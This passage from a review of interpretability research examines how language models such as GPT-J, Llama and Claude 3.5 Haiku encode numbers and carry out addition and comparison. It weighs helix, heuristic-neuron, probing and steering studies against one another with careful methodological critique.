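| remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix produces 86% of the effect of the full state, compared with 73% for the first nine principal components. By definition, no nine directions capture more of the variation in the hidden states than those components do. The helix therefore does better because it keeps the parts that matter for addition, even though it fits the hidden states no more closely.

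Like the straight line, the circle of period 100 carries information about size. Between 0 and 99, its sine has a correlation of −0.78 with the number itself, so much of what the line contributes remains when the line is dropped. Dropping it has little effect, but this doesn't show that the model adds without any sense of size.

The helix does worse than the principal components on three tasks: dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The last result is the hardest to explain if the helix is the complete code for a. The model only has to repeat the number, so the helix should work nearly as well as the full state, but it produces only 68% of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the hidden states probably contain further structure that other tasks use.

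Several controls support the result for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect on the answers. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers did better than the principal components on the remaining 20%. Removing the helix directions from the hidden state harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state, so the model relies heavily on them to add.

None of these controls shows that the ten last digits lie in order around a circle. As with Levy and Geva's probes, the formula could partly fit a code that gives each last digit an arbitrary point, because it contains five of the nine sines and cosines that can describe any such code. Shuffling the numbers destroys that code as thoroughly as it destroys a circle, so it can't distinguish between them.

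### Adding angles: the proposed "Clock"

Numbers placed on a circle can be added by adding their angles. On a clock face, for example, 5 hours after 9 is 2. Earlier researchers found this method in tiny networks trained only on sums that wrap around, and called it the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models use it on all the circles of the helix. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, they assign the steps as follows.

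| Layers | Main components | Proposed step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | feedforward layer | place a and b on helices at their own tokens |
| 9–14 | attention | copy both helices to the last token |
| 14–18 | feedforward layers | combine them into a helix for a + b |
| 19–27 | feedforward layers, a few attention heads | turn the helix for a + b into logits |

For 27 + 68, the circles would work like this:

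| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 68 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 244.8° | 342° | near 95 |

On the circle of period 100, one step is only 3.6 degrees, so an error of 15 degrees would leave anything from 91 to 99 possible. Of these, only 95 ends in 5. But 195 lies at the same point as 95 on all four circles, and some sums in the test are that large. The model needs the straight line or a longer wave to tell the two apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many of the most influential neurons raise and lower logits with a period of 200, and suggest that the need to separate such numbers may be the reason.

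If the last digit is reliable and the coarse components are not, the typical wrong answers to 27 + 68 should be 85 and 105, each 10 away from the correct 95. GPT-J's errors fit this pattern: 45.7% of its numeric wrong answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Failing to carry would also give an answer 10 too low, but then this error should be unusually common when the last digits of the two inputs add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign of that. They suspect instead that the model builds the right helix but makes mistakes when converting it into an answer.

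They also tested how well GPT-J could add with a number line alone. They fitted a straight line to the hidden states after the first layer, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions on it. For sums below 100, this method got fewer than 20% right, while the model itself got more than 80%. The low accuracy is expected, because even such a high R² leaves a typical error of about 2.2 for a sum of two numbers, so only about 18% of sums round to the right integer.

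The evidence for the separate steps is uneven. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, the parallel units within its attention layers, produced 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the helices for a and b to the last token. In some layers, a nine-entry helix for a + b reproduced the effect of that token's hidden state better than 27 principal components did. From layer 19 onward, the feedforward layers act more directly on the logits, which suggests that the model has moved from computing the sum to outputting it.

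The weak point is the step from two helices to one. Adding angles requires multiplication, as in

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y,

and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this calculation in the model. They show that waves in a and b go in and waves in a + b come out, but not that anything in between rotates a circle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for a + b also had less effect on the answer than in the other two models, although the helix for a worked well. They think Llama may use additional methods, possibly because its feedforward layers have a different design.

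This step can't happen in one go. Suppose a neuron's input is the sum of one contribution from a and one from b, and it fires when the total is positive. Its totals for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 add up to the same amount as its totals for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9. If it fires for the first two sums, which both end in 5, it must also fire for at least one of the other two, which end in 4 and 6. So no such neuron can fire for all sums that end in 5 and no others. The model needs an intermediate step, and the rival accounts differ mainly in how they describe it.

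### Rules in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, started from individual neurons and reached a very different conclusion. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. For Llama 3 8B, all inputs and answers were between 0 and 1,000, so each was a single token.

They ran a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and patched in one component at a time from a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". A component matters if patching it makes the original answer less likely or the other prompt's answer more likely. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the feedforward layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. When they fixed everything outside this small set of components at its average, the correct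 answer kept 96% of its strength by their measure. A linear probe could read the answer only from layer 16 of 32 onward, and only at the last token.

They then patched single neurons. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get most answers right, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of those numbers. Others respond when the first number is even, or when dividing the answer by a certain number leaves a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the logit of the right answer a little, and together they make it the most likely one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning many memorised rules without a common procedure.

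An automatic test assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. That figure depends on how strict the test is, and the test required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activate a neuron and the prompts that the rule covers. Ablation provides better evidence. Removing all neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 points from 95%, and by less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues could also predict from the numbers in a problem alone which neurons mattered for it. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply.

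They expected the model to fail on problems that too few rules cover, but the problems Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons supported the correct answer only slightly more strongly on the problems it got right.

The rules also don't seem to replace an earlier method. Nikankin and colleagues examined published snapshots of Pythia-6.9B from throughout its training and found the rules as far back as step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest snapshot that was good at arithmetic. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

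### Tracing one sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Almost all of this evidence comes from small open models, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They trained a second network to imitate the outputs of Haiku's feedforward layers using units called features, of which only a few hundred are active at any token. They then traced how these features influenced each other as Haiku computed one sum, 36 + 59.

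Two paths led to the answer. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activated a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which activated features for sums ending in 5. The rough size and the last digit together give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, which didn't appear in the trace.

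The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers checked the paths by suppressing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, and suppressing the one for a number ending in 9 changed it to 91. Both times the last digit changed while the tens digit stayed at 9, as expected if the two paths are largely separate. The new last digits are harder to explain. The answer 98 would make sense if the model had added 9 to itself, but then the other answer should have been 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2.

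The table entry for 6 + 9 was active not only in written sums but also in a list of references, where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A calculation that the model can reuse in such different texts is more than a memorised answer to a particular prompt, even if it looks like a rule for two digits.

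### Where the accounts conflict

The same neuron can fit both accounts, because the helix describes how the model stores numbers and the rules describe what single neurons do with them. Suppose a neuron in a late layer receives the value cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) and fires only when that value is above 0.9. The value is 1 for sums ending in 5 and at most 0.81 for all others, so the neuron fires exactly when the sum ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would say the neuron reads the circle of period 10, while Nikankin and colleagues would say it implements a rule about remainders.

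Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this kind of description by modelling the inputs of GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, as sums of waves in a, b and a + b. When they put the modelled inputs into the network and fixed all other neurons at their averages, accuracy was roughly 75% of what the same neurons achieve with their real inputs. Waves therefore explain most of what these neurons do, but other patterns may also contribute.

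The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is one of those patterns. A wave of period 100 would be equally strong for results between 250 and 280, so the helix's four periods can't produce this response. Part of the difference may come from the choice of numbers, since the helix was meant only for inputs below 100, while the tests on Llama 3 8B went up to 1,000. Anthropic's researchers also found features for sums that begin with particular digits, which a few waves can't describe either.

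The two accounts conflict over whether the models use an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that language models add using the Clock algorithm. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues call it unlikely that the models have another mechanism based on an algorithm. Both studies include GPT-J, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement.

Neither side's experiments settle the question. Removing the neurons that detect remainders would also break the Clock algorithm. A model that found the answer with memorised rules would still represent it in its usual number code, so a helix for a + b would appear either way. A more informative test would be to rotate only one circle in the representation of a by a fixed angle and see whether the answer shifts by the same amount for every b. The shift should be uniform if the model uses a single procedure, but missing or different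 for some values of b if it uses a collection of separate rules.

The studies also conflict over which parts of the model do the calculation. Zhou and colleagues say that attention mainly performs the exact part of addition, such as finding the last digit. In the other two studies of open models, attention mostly copies information and the feedforward layers do the calculation. These findings may be compatible. Zhou and colleagues measured which parts write the last digit into the output. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a few late attention heads in GPT-J that take the finished sum from earlier feedforward layers and pass it on to the logits. If GPT-2 XL has similar heads, removing fast waves from attention would make the last digit less accurate even though attention hadn't computed it. Nobody seems to have checked this.

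All of these accounts except Anthropic's concern models that receive each number as one token. For 27 + 68, a model with one token per digit has to compute the carry from 7 + 8 before it writes the 9, but it can leave the 5 for the next step. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that such models must have additional methods for combining digits, and Nikankin and colleagues grant that studying these models might lead to a different conclusion about algorithms. *Modular Arithmetic* looks for a separate circuit for each digit position. Separate circuits would fit Zhu and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, in which single digits changed the answer by their place value. A circuit for each digit and a helix for the whole number are compatible explanations if they describe models that tokenize numbers differently.

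The right account may also differ between operations. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* argues that models learn shortcuts for multiplication rather than the algorithm, starting with shortcuts that need only a few input tokens and adding more complex ones as training goes on. In problems with more than two numbers, the model may also have to keep an intermediate result. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues, in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, isolated such partial sums in Llama 3.1 8B and three older open models as they added three numbers.

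### Steering wrong answers and detecting errors

If models encode their answers as waves, shifting a hidden state toward the encoding of the correct answer should correct mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues doubted that such steering would improve arithmetic much, and suggested that better arithmetic may require changes to training or model design. Štefánik and colleagues tried steering on multiplication and division in three models.

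They first trained sine probes to read the correct result from the hidden state just before the answer. For each integer y from 0 to 999, they then searched for a vector e(y) that the probe reads as y. Whenever the model was about to give a wrong answer, they replaced the hidden state h in one of the later layers with a mixture,

α·h + (1 − α)·e(y),

where y is the correct answer. This fixed up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division.

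The method can't be used to correct the model's arithmetic in practice, because it requires knowing the answer in advance. The two figures are also the best cases, with α chosen separately for each layer, operation and probe. But they are evidence that the model uses the representation the probe decodes. Zhu and colleagues could not set an exact answer by moving the representation along a single line, whereas here a vector built from many waves often did.

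The model sometimes represents the right answer internally but writes a wrong one. In Štefánik and colleagues' tests, a sine probe found the correct result in at least one layer for 57% of the wrong subtractions, 26% of the wrong multiplications and 94% of the wrong divisions. This measure is lenient, because a correct reading in any single layer counts. The division figure is also hard to interpret. The model got only 5.9% of the divisions right, so many of its errors may come from how it writes the answer rather than from the calculation.

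Some layers seem to damage a result that was already correct. When Štefánik and colleagues skipped one such layer in Llama 3.2 3B, multiplication accuracy rose from 90.4% to 92.9%. Skipping either of two other suspected layers didn't improve multiplication, but for division, skipping any of the three layers they tried reduced errors.

A detector can predict errors without being given the correct answer by comparing the model's internal result with its written answer. Sun and colleagues built one from their Gemma 2 2B probes, which read the first digit of the model's answer and of the correct sum. If the two digits differ, the detector predicts an error. This detector and similar ones were right more than 90% of the time on three-digit sums, where guessing would give 50%. Without further training, they were right about 85% of the time on the intermediate steps of word problems that involve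 only addition. The model had to write these steps as equations, so the detectors might do worse on free text.

Sun and colleagues then used one detector to decide when the model should retry a step. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of those were wrong. After each flagged step, they added a short message saying that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo it. This corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 of the correct steps that had been flagged unchanged. Detecting an error was therefore much easier than getting the model to fix it, at least when the message didn't include the digit that the probe had read.

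## Comparing two numbers: what hidden states contain and what models answer

Models sometimes write a wrong sum even when a probe can read the right one from their hidden states. Some models also do little better than chance at choosing the larger of two numbers, even when a probe finds the right answer in their hidden states. Choosing the larger number should be easier than adding the two, because rough estimates are enough unless the numbers are close.

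### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and examined its predictions for the last two digits. Since a war can't end before it starts, the model should favour numbers above 32. They measured this with

Σ p(y) for y > s, minus Σ p(y) for y ≤ s,

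where s is the last two digits of the start year and p(y) is the probability of the ending y. The score is 1 if all the probability falls on later years. Over 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored 0.82.

To find the parts responsible, they changed the start year to one ending in 01, which makes almost any end year possible, and fed this version to some parts of the model and the original to others. Seven attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last few feedforward layers then raise the probabilities of later years. The score was 0.73, or 89.5% of the original, when only this circuit received the real start year, and −0.37 when everything except the circuit received it.

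The hidden states entering these feedforward layers are ordered by start year, which looks like a number line. But when Hanna and colleagues removed the dimensions showing this order, the model's performance hardly changed. Removing the linearly readable information about the year from the attention heads' output lowered the score only to 0.65. The feedforward layers may instead respond to each start year separately and raise the probability of the years they have learned can follow it.

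The circuit also handled price ranges, so it isn't limited to historical facts. But GPT-2 also used it where it gave the wrong answer. When the prompt said that a war ended in 1732 and started in "17", the model again predicted endings above 32, although the start year should have been earlier. When the prompt was "1732 is smaller than 17", a larger ending would have been right, but the model repeated 32. A general ability to compare numbers by their position on a number line should have worked in both cases.

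### Similar vectors and remembered years

*Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for the effects that psychologists find when people compare numbers. It covered six models with roughly 110 to 140 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between the models' vectors for the numbers 1 to 9, without asking the models to compare the numbers. They assumed that two numbers are harder to tell apart the more similar their vectors are, an assumption Hu and colleagues later relied on too.

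Average similarity fell almost linearly as the difference between the numbers grew, with an R² of about 0.95. The size effect was clear only for digits, with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.60 or less for number words. These values are based on at most eight averages per model and layer, so they don't reflect how much individual pairs varied. When the researchers arranged the numbers on a single line to match the similarities, 9 often lay too far from 8. They suggest this may be related to the use of 9 in bargain prices.

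Such similarities probably don't predict how difficult a comparison is for a model. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) asked GPT-3 directly which of two numbers was larger. Its confidence in the right answer was so high that no distance effect could appear. The effect did appear when GPT-3 compared the sizes of animals, where its confidence grew with the difference in size.

*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* asked models to compare numbers from memory, as in "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" The researchers first removed people and places whose values Llama 3 8B couldn't recall. Llama then answered 76% of the birth-year questions correctly with the best of ten wordings and 50% with the worst. Qwen 2.5 7B ranged from 4% to 58%. Guessing between yes and no should give about 50%, so Qwen's lowest scores probably mean that it often didn't answer with a plain yes or no.

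The researchers then moved the hidden state at the second person's name along a direction that predicts birth year. This changed the answer more often than moving it in a random direction did, but only in about the first half of the layers. They counted any change of answer as a success. If the model compares the two years, making the second person younger should only turn "no" into "yes". A stronger test would count only those changes. The experiment shows that the direction affects the comparison, but not that the model uses it as a scale.

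### Which is larger, 5.7 × 10^2 or 580?

Yuchi and colleagues asked the same kind of question about numbers written in the prompt. Each pair had one number in scientific notation and one in ordinary notation. They made 1,400 pairs for each length from two to nine digits and kept 1,600 of the 11,200 for testing. The models saw one worked example before each question and had to answer immediately.

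For comparison, Yuchi and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden state h at the last token of the question, without the worked example. It is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the first number a is larger than the second number b as

P(a > b) = σ(w·h + c),

where σ squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. The table compares its accuracy with the models' own answers. The last two columns give the accuracy of the answers after two kinds of further training.

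| Model | Answers | Classifier | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with a classifier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
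| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |

GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model from 2025, answered 94.2% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1-mini 92.1%. There are no classifier results for these two because their hidden states aren't public.

The smaller models score low because they have difficulty converting one number and comparing it with the other without writing anything down in between. Yuchi and colleagues report that models compare two numerals in the same notation with 100% accuracy and can also give the value of 5.7 × 10^2.

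Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, whatever the values were. Yuchi and colleagues suspected that the models were copying the position of the right answer in the worked example, so they swapped the example's two numbers. Llama 2 then chose the first number every time, and Mistral showed a weaker tendency to do the same. (They say the right answer came second in the original example, but it comes first in the prompt they print, so one of the two must be a mistake.) If a model is copying a position, a score of 50% isn't evidence that it can't compare the numbers.

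More examples helped every model, but the gains were small by the fifth. Even with five examples, the 7B and 8B models answered roughly at chance when the two numbers differed by less than about 7%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75% to 85% of these close pairs right.

### How a classifier can beat the model it reads

Most of the gap between the classifiers' accuracy and that of the models' answers seems to come from unequal training, though Yuchi and colleagues describe it as hidden knowledge. The classifiers were trained on 8,000 labelled questions, while the models were given one example. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 8,000 questions, the models' average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%, compared with 96.4% for the classifiers. This reduced the gap from 39 percentage points to about five, and Llama 3.1 did better than its classifier.

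The classifier may also do part of the comparison itself. Suppose the last hidden state contains estimates of log a along one direction and log b along another. The sign of their difference shows which number is larger. Because the difference is a weighted sum, a linear classifier can learn to compute it even if the model never does.

A classifier may not even need the two numbers' values to tell which is larger. The description of the data suggests that both numbers in a pair have the same number of digits. If so, and if every first digit from 1 to 9 is equally likely, comparing only the first digits and guessing when they match gives the right answer 94.4% of the time. Two of the seven classifiers scored close to this. The best, at 98% to 99%, must use more than the first digit.

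To check whether the models themselves compare the numbers, Yuchi and colleagues tested the classifiers against two other methods. One takes the regression probe's estimate of each number and picks the larger. Its accuracy falls when the numbers differ by less than a factor of two. About 60% of pairs would be this close if both numbers had the same length and were evenly distributed. The other method uses a probe for log₂(a/b) at the end of the question, and loses less accuracy on close pairs. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much more accurate on close pairs than either method, so Yuchi and colleagues conclude that these models probably compare the numbers internally.

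This is reasonable evidence, but logistic regression gives most weight to pairs near the boundary between "larger" and "smaller", whereas linear regression minimizes error over the whole range. A classifier can therefore do better on close pairs even when both methods have the same information. A useful control would be to train the classifier on prompts that contain two numbers but ask about something else. If it did as well there, its success on comparison prompts would not show that the question made the model compare the numbers.

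The first method performs at chance on the closest pairs, which is worse than the probes' small errors suggest. This may be because the probes' estimates are slightly higher for one notation than for the other. Each pair has one number in each notation, so a consistent shift would put about half of the closest pairs in the wrong order.

Even if a model compares the two numbers internally, it may not use the result in its answer. Yuchi and colleagues point out that they didn't test this by changing the hidden states. They found that models whose first three layers supported better probes also answered more accurately. But they compared only seven models, and two of those answered mostly according to where the answer appeared in the example.

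### Training the hidden states to compare

Yuchi and colleagues then tried to improve the answers by improving the hidden states. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises L_LM, the model's error in predicting the text of the answer. They added the classifier's error L_cls at a layer about 90% of the way through the model:

L = L_LM + 0.02 · L_cls.

This raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%, which removed more than a third of the errors. But about half of the gain came from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Llama 2 got only two more of the 1,600 test questions right, and Llama 3.1 got ten fewer right.

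Yuchi and colleagues see this as evidence that better internal representations lead to better answers. But the added term uses the same labels as the answer and acts on the hidden state from which the model starts to write it, so it may just be a second, more direct way to teach the task. Adding a term for the sizes of the individual numbers is a better test of whether representing size more accurately improves the answers. They tried this too, and it didn't help. They suggest that the model already represented the sizes accurately enough to leave little room for improvement.

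### Weber fractions in models' answers

Cacioli tested whether models' comparisons follow Weber's law, using the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The main task had 1,500 pairs of quantities in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". The larger quantity in each pair was between 1.05 and 3 times the smaller.

| Task | Example | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
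| Different formats | three dozen or twenty-eight | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Estimated arithmetic | 47% of 89 or 38% of 112 | 57.9% | 69.0% |
| Quantities in a short context | two amounts in a short text | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| Two numerals | 47 or 83 | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Durations | 1 year or 200 days | 47.9% | 47.1% |
| Distances | lengths in mixed units | 49.7% | 50.0% |

On the main task, Llama's accuracy rose from 75% at the smallest ratio to 89% at the largest, and the ratio predicted its answers better than the difference did. Cacioli estimates a Weber fraction of 0.20, meaning that Llama needs a difference of about 20% to tell two quantities apart. This is within the 0.10 to 0.25 range Cacioli gives for people. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36, so Llama's discrimination could be much finer than people's or clearly coarser. The estimate for Qwen 2.5 7B was similar, at 0.18,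 with an interval from 0.04 to 1.53. Mistral's estimate was 0.53, reported without an interval, and the difference predicted its answers better than the ratio did.

Llama's accuracy also changes too little with the ratio to fit a simple noisy number line. With a Weber fraction of 0.20, such a line would predict about 57% correct answers at a ratio of 1.05 and nearly 100% at a ratio of 3, but Llama scored 75% and 89%. Cacioli corrects the Weber fraction for a preference for one answer position. That preference could explain the errors at the largest ratio, but hardly the good score at the smallest. Llama more likely handled some pairs of expressions exactly and did poorly on others, regardless of their ratio. Levy and Geva found that Llama's errors on ordinary numerals hardly depended on how close the numbers were.

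Mistral scored 50% on pairs of numerals because it always favoured one position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral has a number line but can't use it to answer, and rules out formatting as the cause because Llama received the same template. Yet the two models scored 97.6% and 99.4% on the numeral comparisons in Cacioli's first intervention test, so Mistral can compare numerals almost perfectly in at least one format. It also scored 75% on the harder main task, which it couldn't have done without using the quantities.

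Format had an equally large effect on the main task. The prompts Cacioli planned before collecting data lacked A and B labels and the models' chat template. With these prompts, accuracy was 50%, and the models again chose one position more often. Adding the labels and template raised accuracy to the figures in the table, although the quantities were the same. The base version of Llama, which had no training in following instructions, also scored 50%. Cacioli infers that the number line comes from pre-training and the ability to use it from instruction tuning. The result fits this, but a base model may also fail because it doesn't recognise what kind of answer the prompt requires.

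The chance-level scores for durations and distances are hard to interpret for a different reason. Cacioli found logarithmic spacing for both, and so describes them as cases of structure without competence. But the questions mixed units, so a model had to convert years into days, for example, before comparing them. Because the hidden states for equal amounts in different units weren't similar, Cacioli's plan required a single-unit version of the test. Cacioli didn't run it, reasoning that the models were at chance regardless of format. That can't be known without the test, because the unit conversion may have caused the chance-level scores.

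### Pushing hidden states towards larger numbers

Cacioli also tested whether models use the direction that encodes size. Cacioli found this direction with a regression on the 26 test numbers, then pushed the hidden states along it by varying amounts while the models answered 200 comparison questions. Ten random directions served as controls. The first attempt used pairs of numerals, which were so easy for the models that the pushes had little effect. The table gives the results for the main task. The effect is the average absolute change in the probability of an answer.

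| Model and layer | Effect | Compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.1 times as large |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 23 | 0.001 or 0.011 | 1.2 times as large |
| Mistral 7B, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.9 times as large |
| Mistral 7B, layer 22 | 0.001 | 2.3 times as large |

The logarithmic spacing is clearest in layers 23 and 22, where the push had the smallest specific effects. For Llama's layer 23, Cacioli reports an effect of 0.001 in a table but 0.011 in the text, where the random directions have an effect of 0.009. The factor of 1.2 fits both figures, so there is little sign of a specific effect with either figure, but the size of the change is uncertain by a factor of ten. Even in layer 5, the direction moved the probability by only 2.8 percentage points.

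These results don't show that the late number line is useless. Many other directions would have fitted the 26 numbers equally well, and Cacioli tested only one. Cacioli also grants that pushing along a straight line may miss information that the model stores along a curve or in several directions.

The effect of a push also depends on its token position. If Cacioli changed the hidden states at the numbers, we should expect a weak effect in late layers, because the model may already have moved the information it needs to the last token, as Mistral did in Zhu and colleagues' addition tests. The birth-year interventions also stopped working about halfway through the models. A model could therefore use a number's size early on and leave an ordered but unused copy of it at the number's position.

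### 9.9 or 9.11?

Language models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, one of the surprising mistakes that motivated *Number Cookbook* (2024), a benchmark of basic number skills. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes this error to tokenization. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". In Ni's account, the model then compares the last tokens and finds that 11 is larger than 9. Token indices are arbitrary, so the model can't be comparing those, as Ni's wording suggests it does. But it could have learned to treat the part after the point as a whole number, since section 9.11 of a document comes after section 9.9.

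Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because the same model can get the same comparison right or wrong depending on the wording around the numbers. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model answered wrongly in a question-and-answer format and almost always did so in its chat format, but it answered correctly in a simpler format.

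The evidence is weaker than it appears from the 1,000 runs per format. Sandoval set the temperature to zero, which makes a model output its most likely next token, so repeated runs of one prompt are close to a single observation. In the question-and-answer format, the error occurred for only two of the five pairs of decimals, 9.8 with 9.11 and 10.9 with 10.11. The model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, which would be split in the same way. The appendix lists a question-and-answer prompt as the one that works, but the main text says that this format always fails.

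Sandoval then copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the successful format into the failing one, and the model answered correctly. Copying in the reverse direction produced the error. This supports the view that the model can compare the two numbers and that the format interferes. But the fix didn't work for 10.9 and 10.11, so it may be specific to one question.

Sandoval also reports error rates for other models, from 5% for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B to 100% for Llama 3.1 8B. These rates are unreliable because each model supposedly ran ten times, and ten runs can't produce a rate of 5% or 95%.

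Ni ran the *Number Cookbook* tasks on three commercial models that now have successors. The scores below cover all 44 combinations of task and notation, including arithmetic, so they don't measure comparison alone.

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

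Claude Opus 4.6 compared decimals with at least 90% accuracy up to much greater lengths than the other two models, while GPT-5.4 was strong on whole numbers. Ni sees this as support for the tokenization account. But the models also differ in size, training data and many other ways, so the contrast can't show that the tokenizer is the cause.

Extended reasoning lets a model write out intermediate steps, such as converting one notation into another, before it answers. With longer numbers, it raised Gemini's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on arithmetic and digit manipulation, but by only 9 points on the group of tasks that includes comparison and conversion between notations. Ni concludes that written reasoning helps a model carry out a procedure but can't change how it takes in the numbers. However, accuracy in the second group started higher, so it also had less room to rise.

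## Precision on large, rare, decimal and written-out numbers

All three commercial models that Ni tested did worse on longer numbers. This could be because the models represent long numbers less precisely, or because they represent them well but make mistakes when using them. Probes can help distinguish these causes, though a low score may also result from a flaw in the probe.

### Long numbers

Zhu and colleagues tested how precision changes as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B process an eight-digit number one digit at a time. At the "3" in 12345678, for example, they trained a probe to estimate 123. The probes worked at every position, so the models seem to keep a running value. As more digits accumulated, the share of estimates within 1% of the correct value fell substantially, but R² and the squared error of the logarithm stayed about the same.

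This seems contradictory. A margin of 1% grows with the number, so the share within the margin should stay the same if the error in the logarithm does. Most likely, the error does grow, but too little to show up in the other measures. For example, if the typical error in log₂ x doubles from 0.03 to 0.06, the share within 1% falls from 37% to 19%, while R² for numbers of one length falls only from 0.999 to 0.995.

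Some of the decline may come from the probe. If Zhu and colleagues trained it on 80% of the 1,000 questions with eight-digit numbers, as in their main experiment, the training data included every two-digit beginning several times, but only about 59% of the three-digit beginnings and 9% of the four-digit ones. The probe could therefore memorise the short beginnings but not the long ones. Memorising can't explain why precision fell less in Mistral than in Llama 2, though, because both models processed the same questions digit by digit. That difference is better evidence that the models themselves lose precision.

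Accuracy on addition also dropped sharply at six digits, especially in Llama 2, and Zhu and colleagues suspect the two drops are connected. But their interventions suggested that Mistral adds the digits at each position without using the running value. If Llama 2 does the same, an imprecise running value would not necessarily make its sums wrong.

Reading a long number exactly requires a different probe. Štefánik and colleagues put numbers of two to six tokens, from 10^3 to 10^18, into BBC news articles and took the hidden state at each number's last token. In Llama 3.2 1B, whose tokens hold up to three digits, sine probes recovered the token just before the last with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, which start at 10^9, and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

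Tuned Lens, a general-purpose tool for decoding hidden states, did much worse. It recovered number tokens at most two steps back, with only about 50% accuracy, although it could sometimes recover ordinary words five steps back. This low score reflects the tool more than the model. Tuned Lens learns a linear correction for each layer so that the model's final output step can decode that layer's hidden state. Its training target is the model's final prediction, so nothing in the training rewards it for recovering a token that the model has already processed. It also compares the hidden state with a separate output vector for each token, whereas the sine probe describes all 1,000 number tokens with one formula.

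The drop for numbers longer than three tokens may be a real limit on what one hidden state contains, but it doesn't necessarily limit the model. Attention gives later layers access to every earlier token, so the model can work with a long number without storing all of it in one hidden state.

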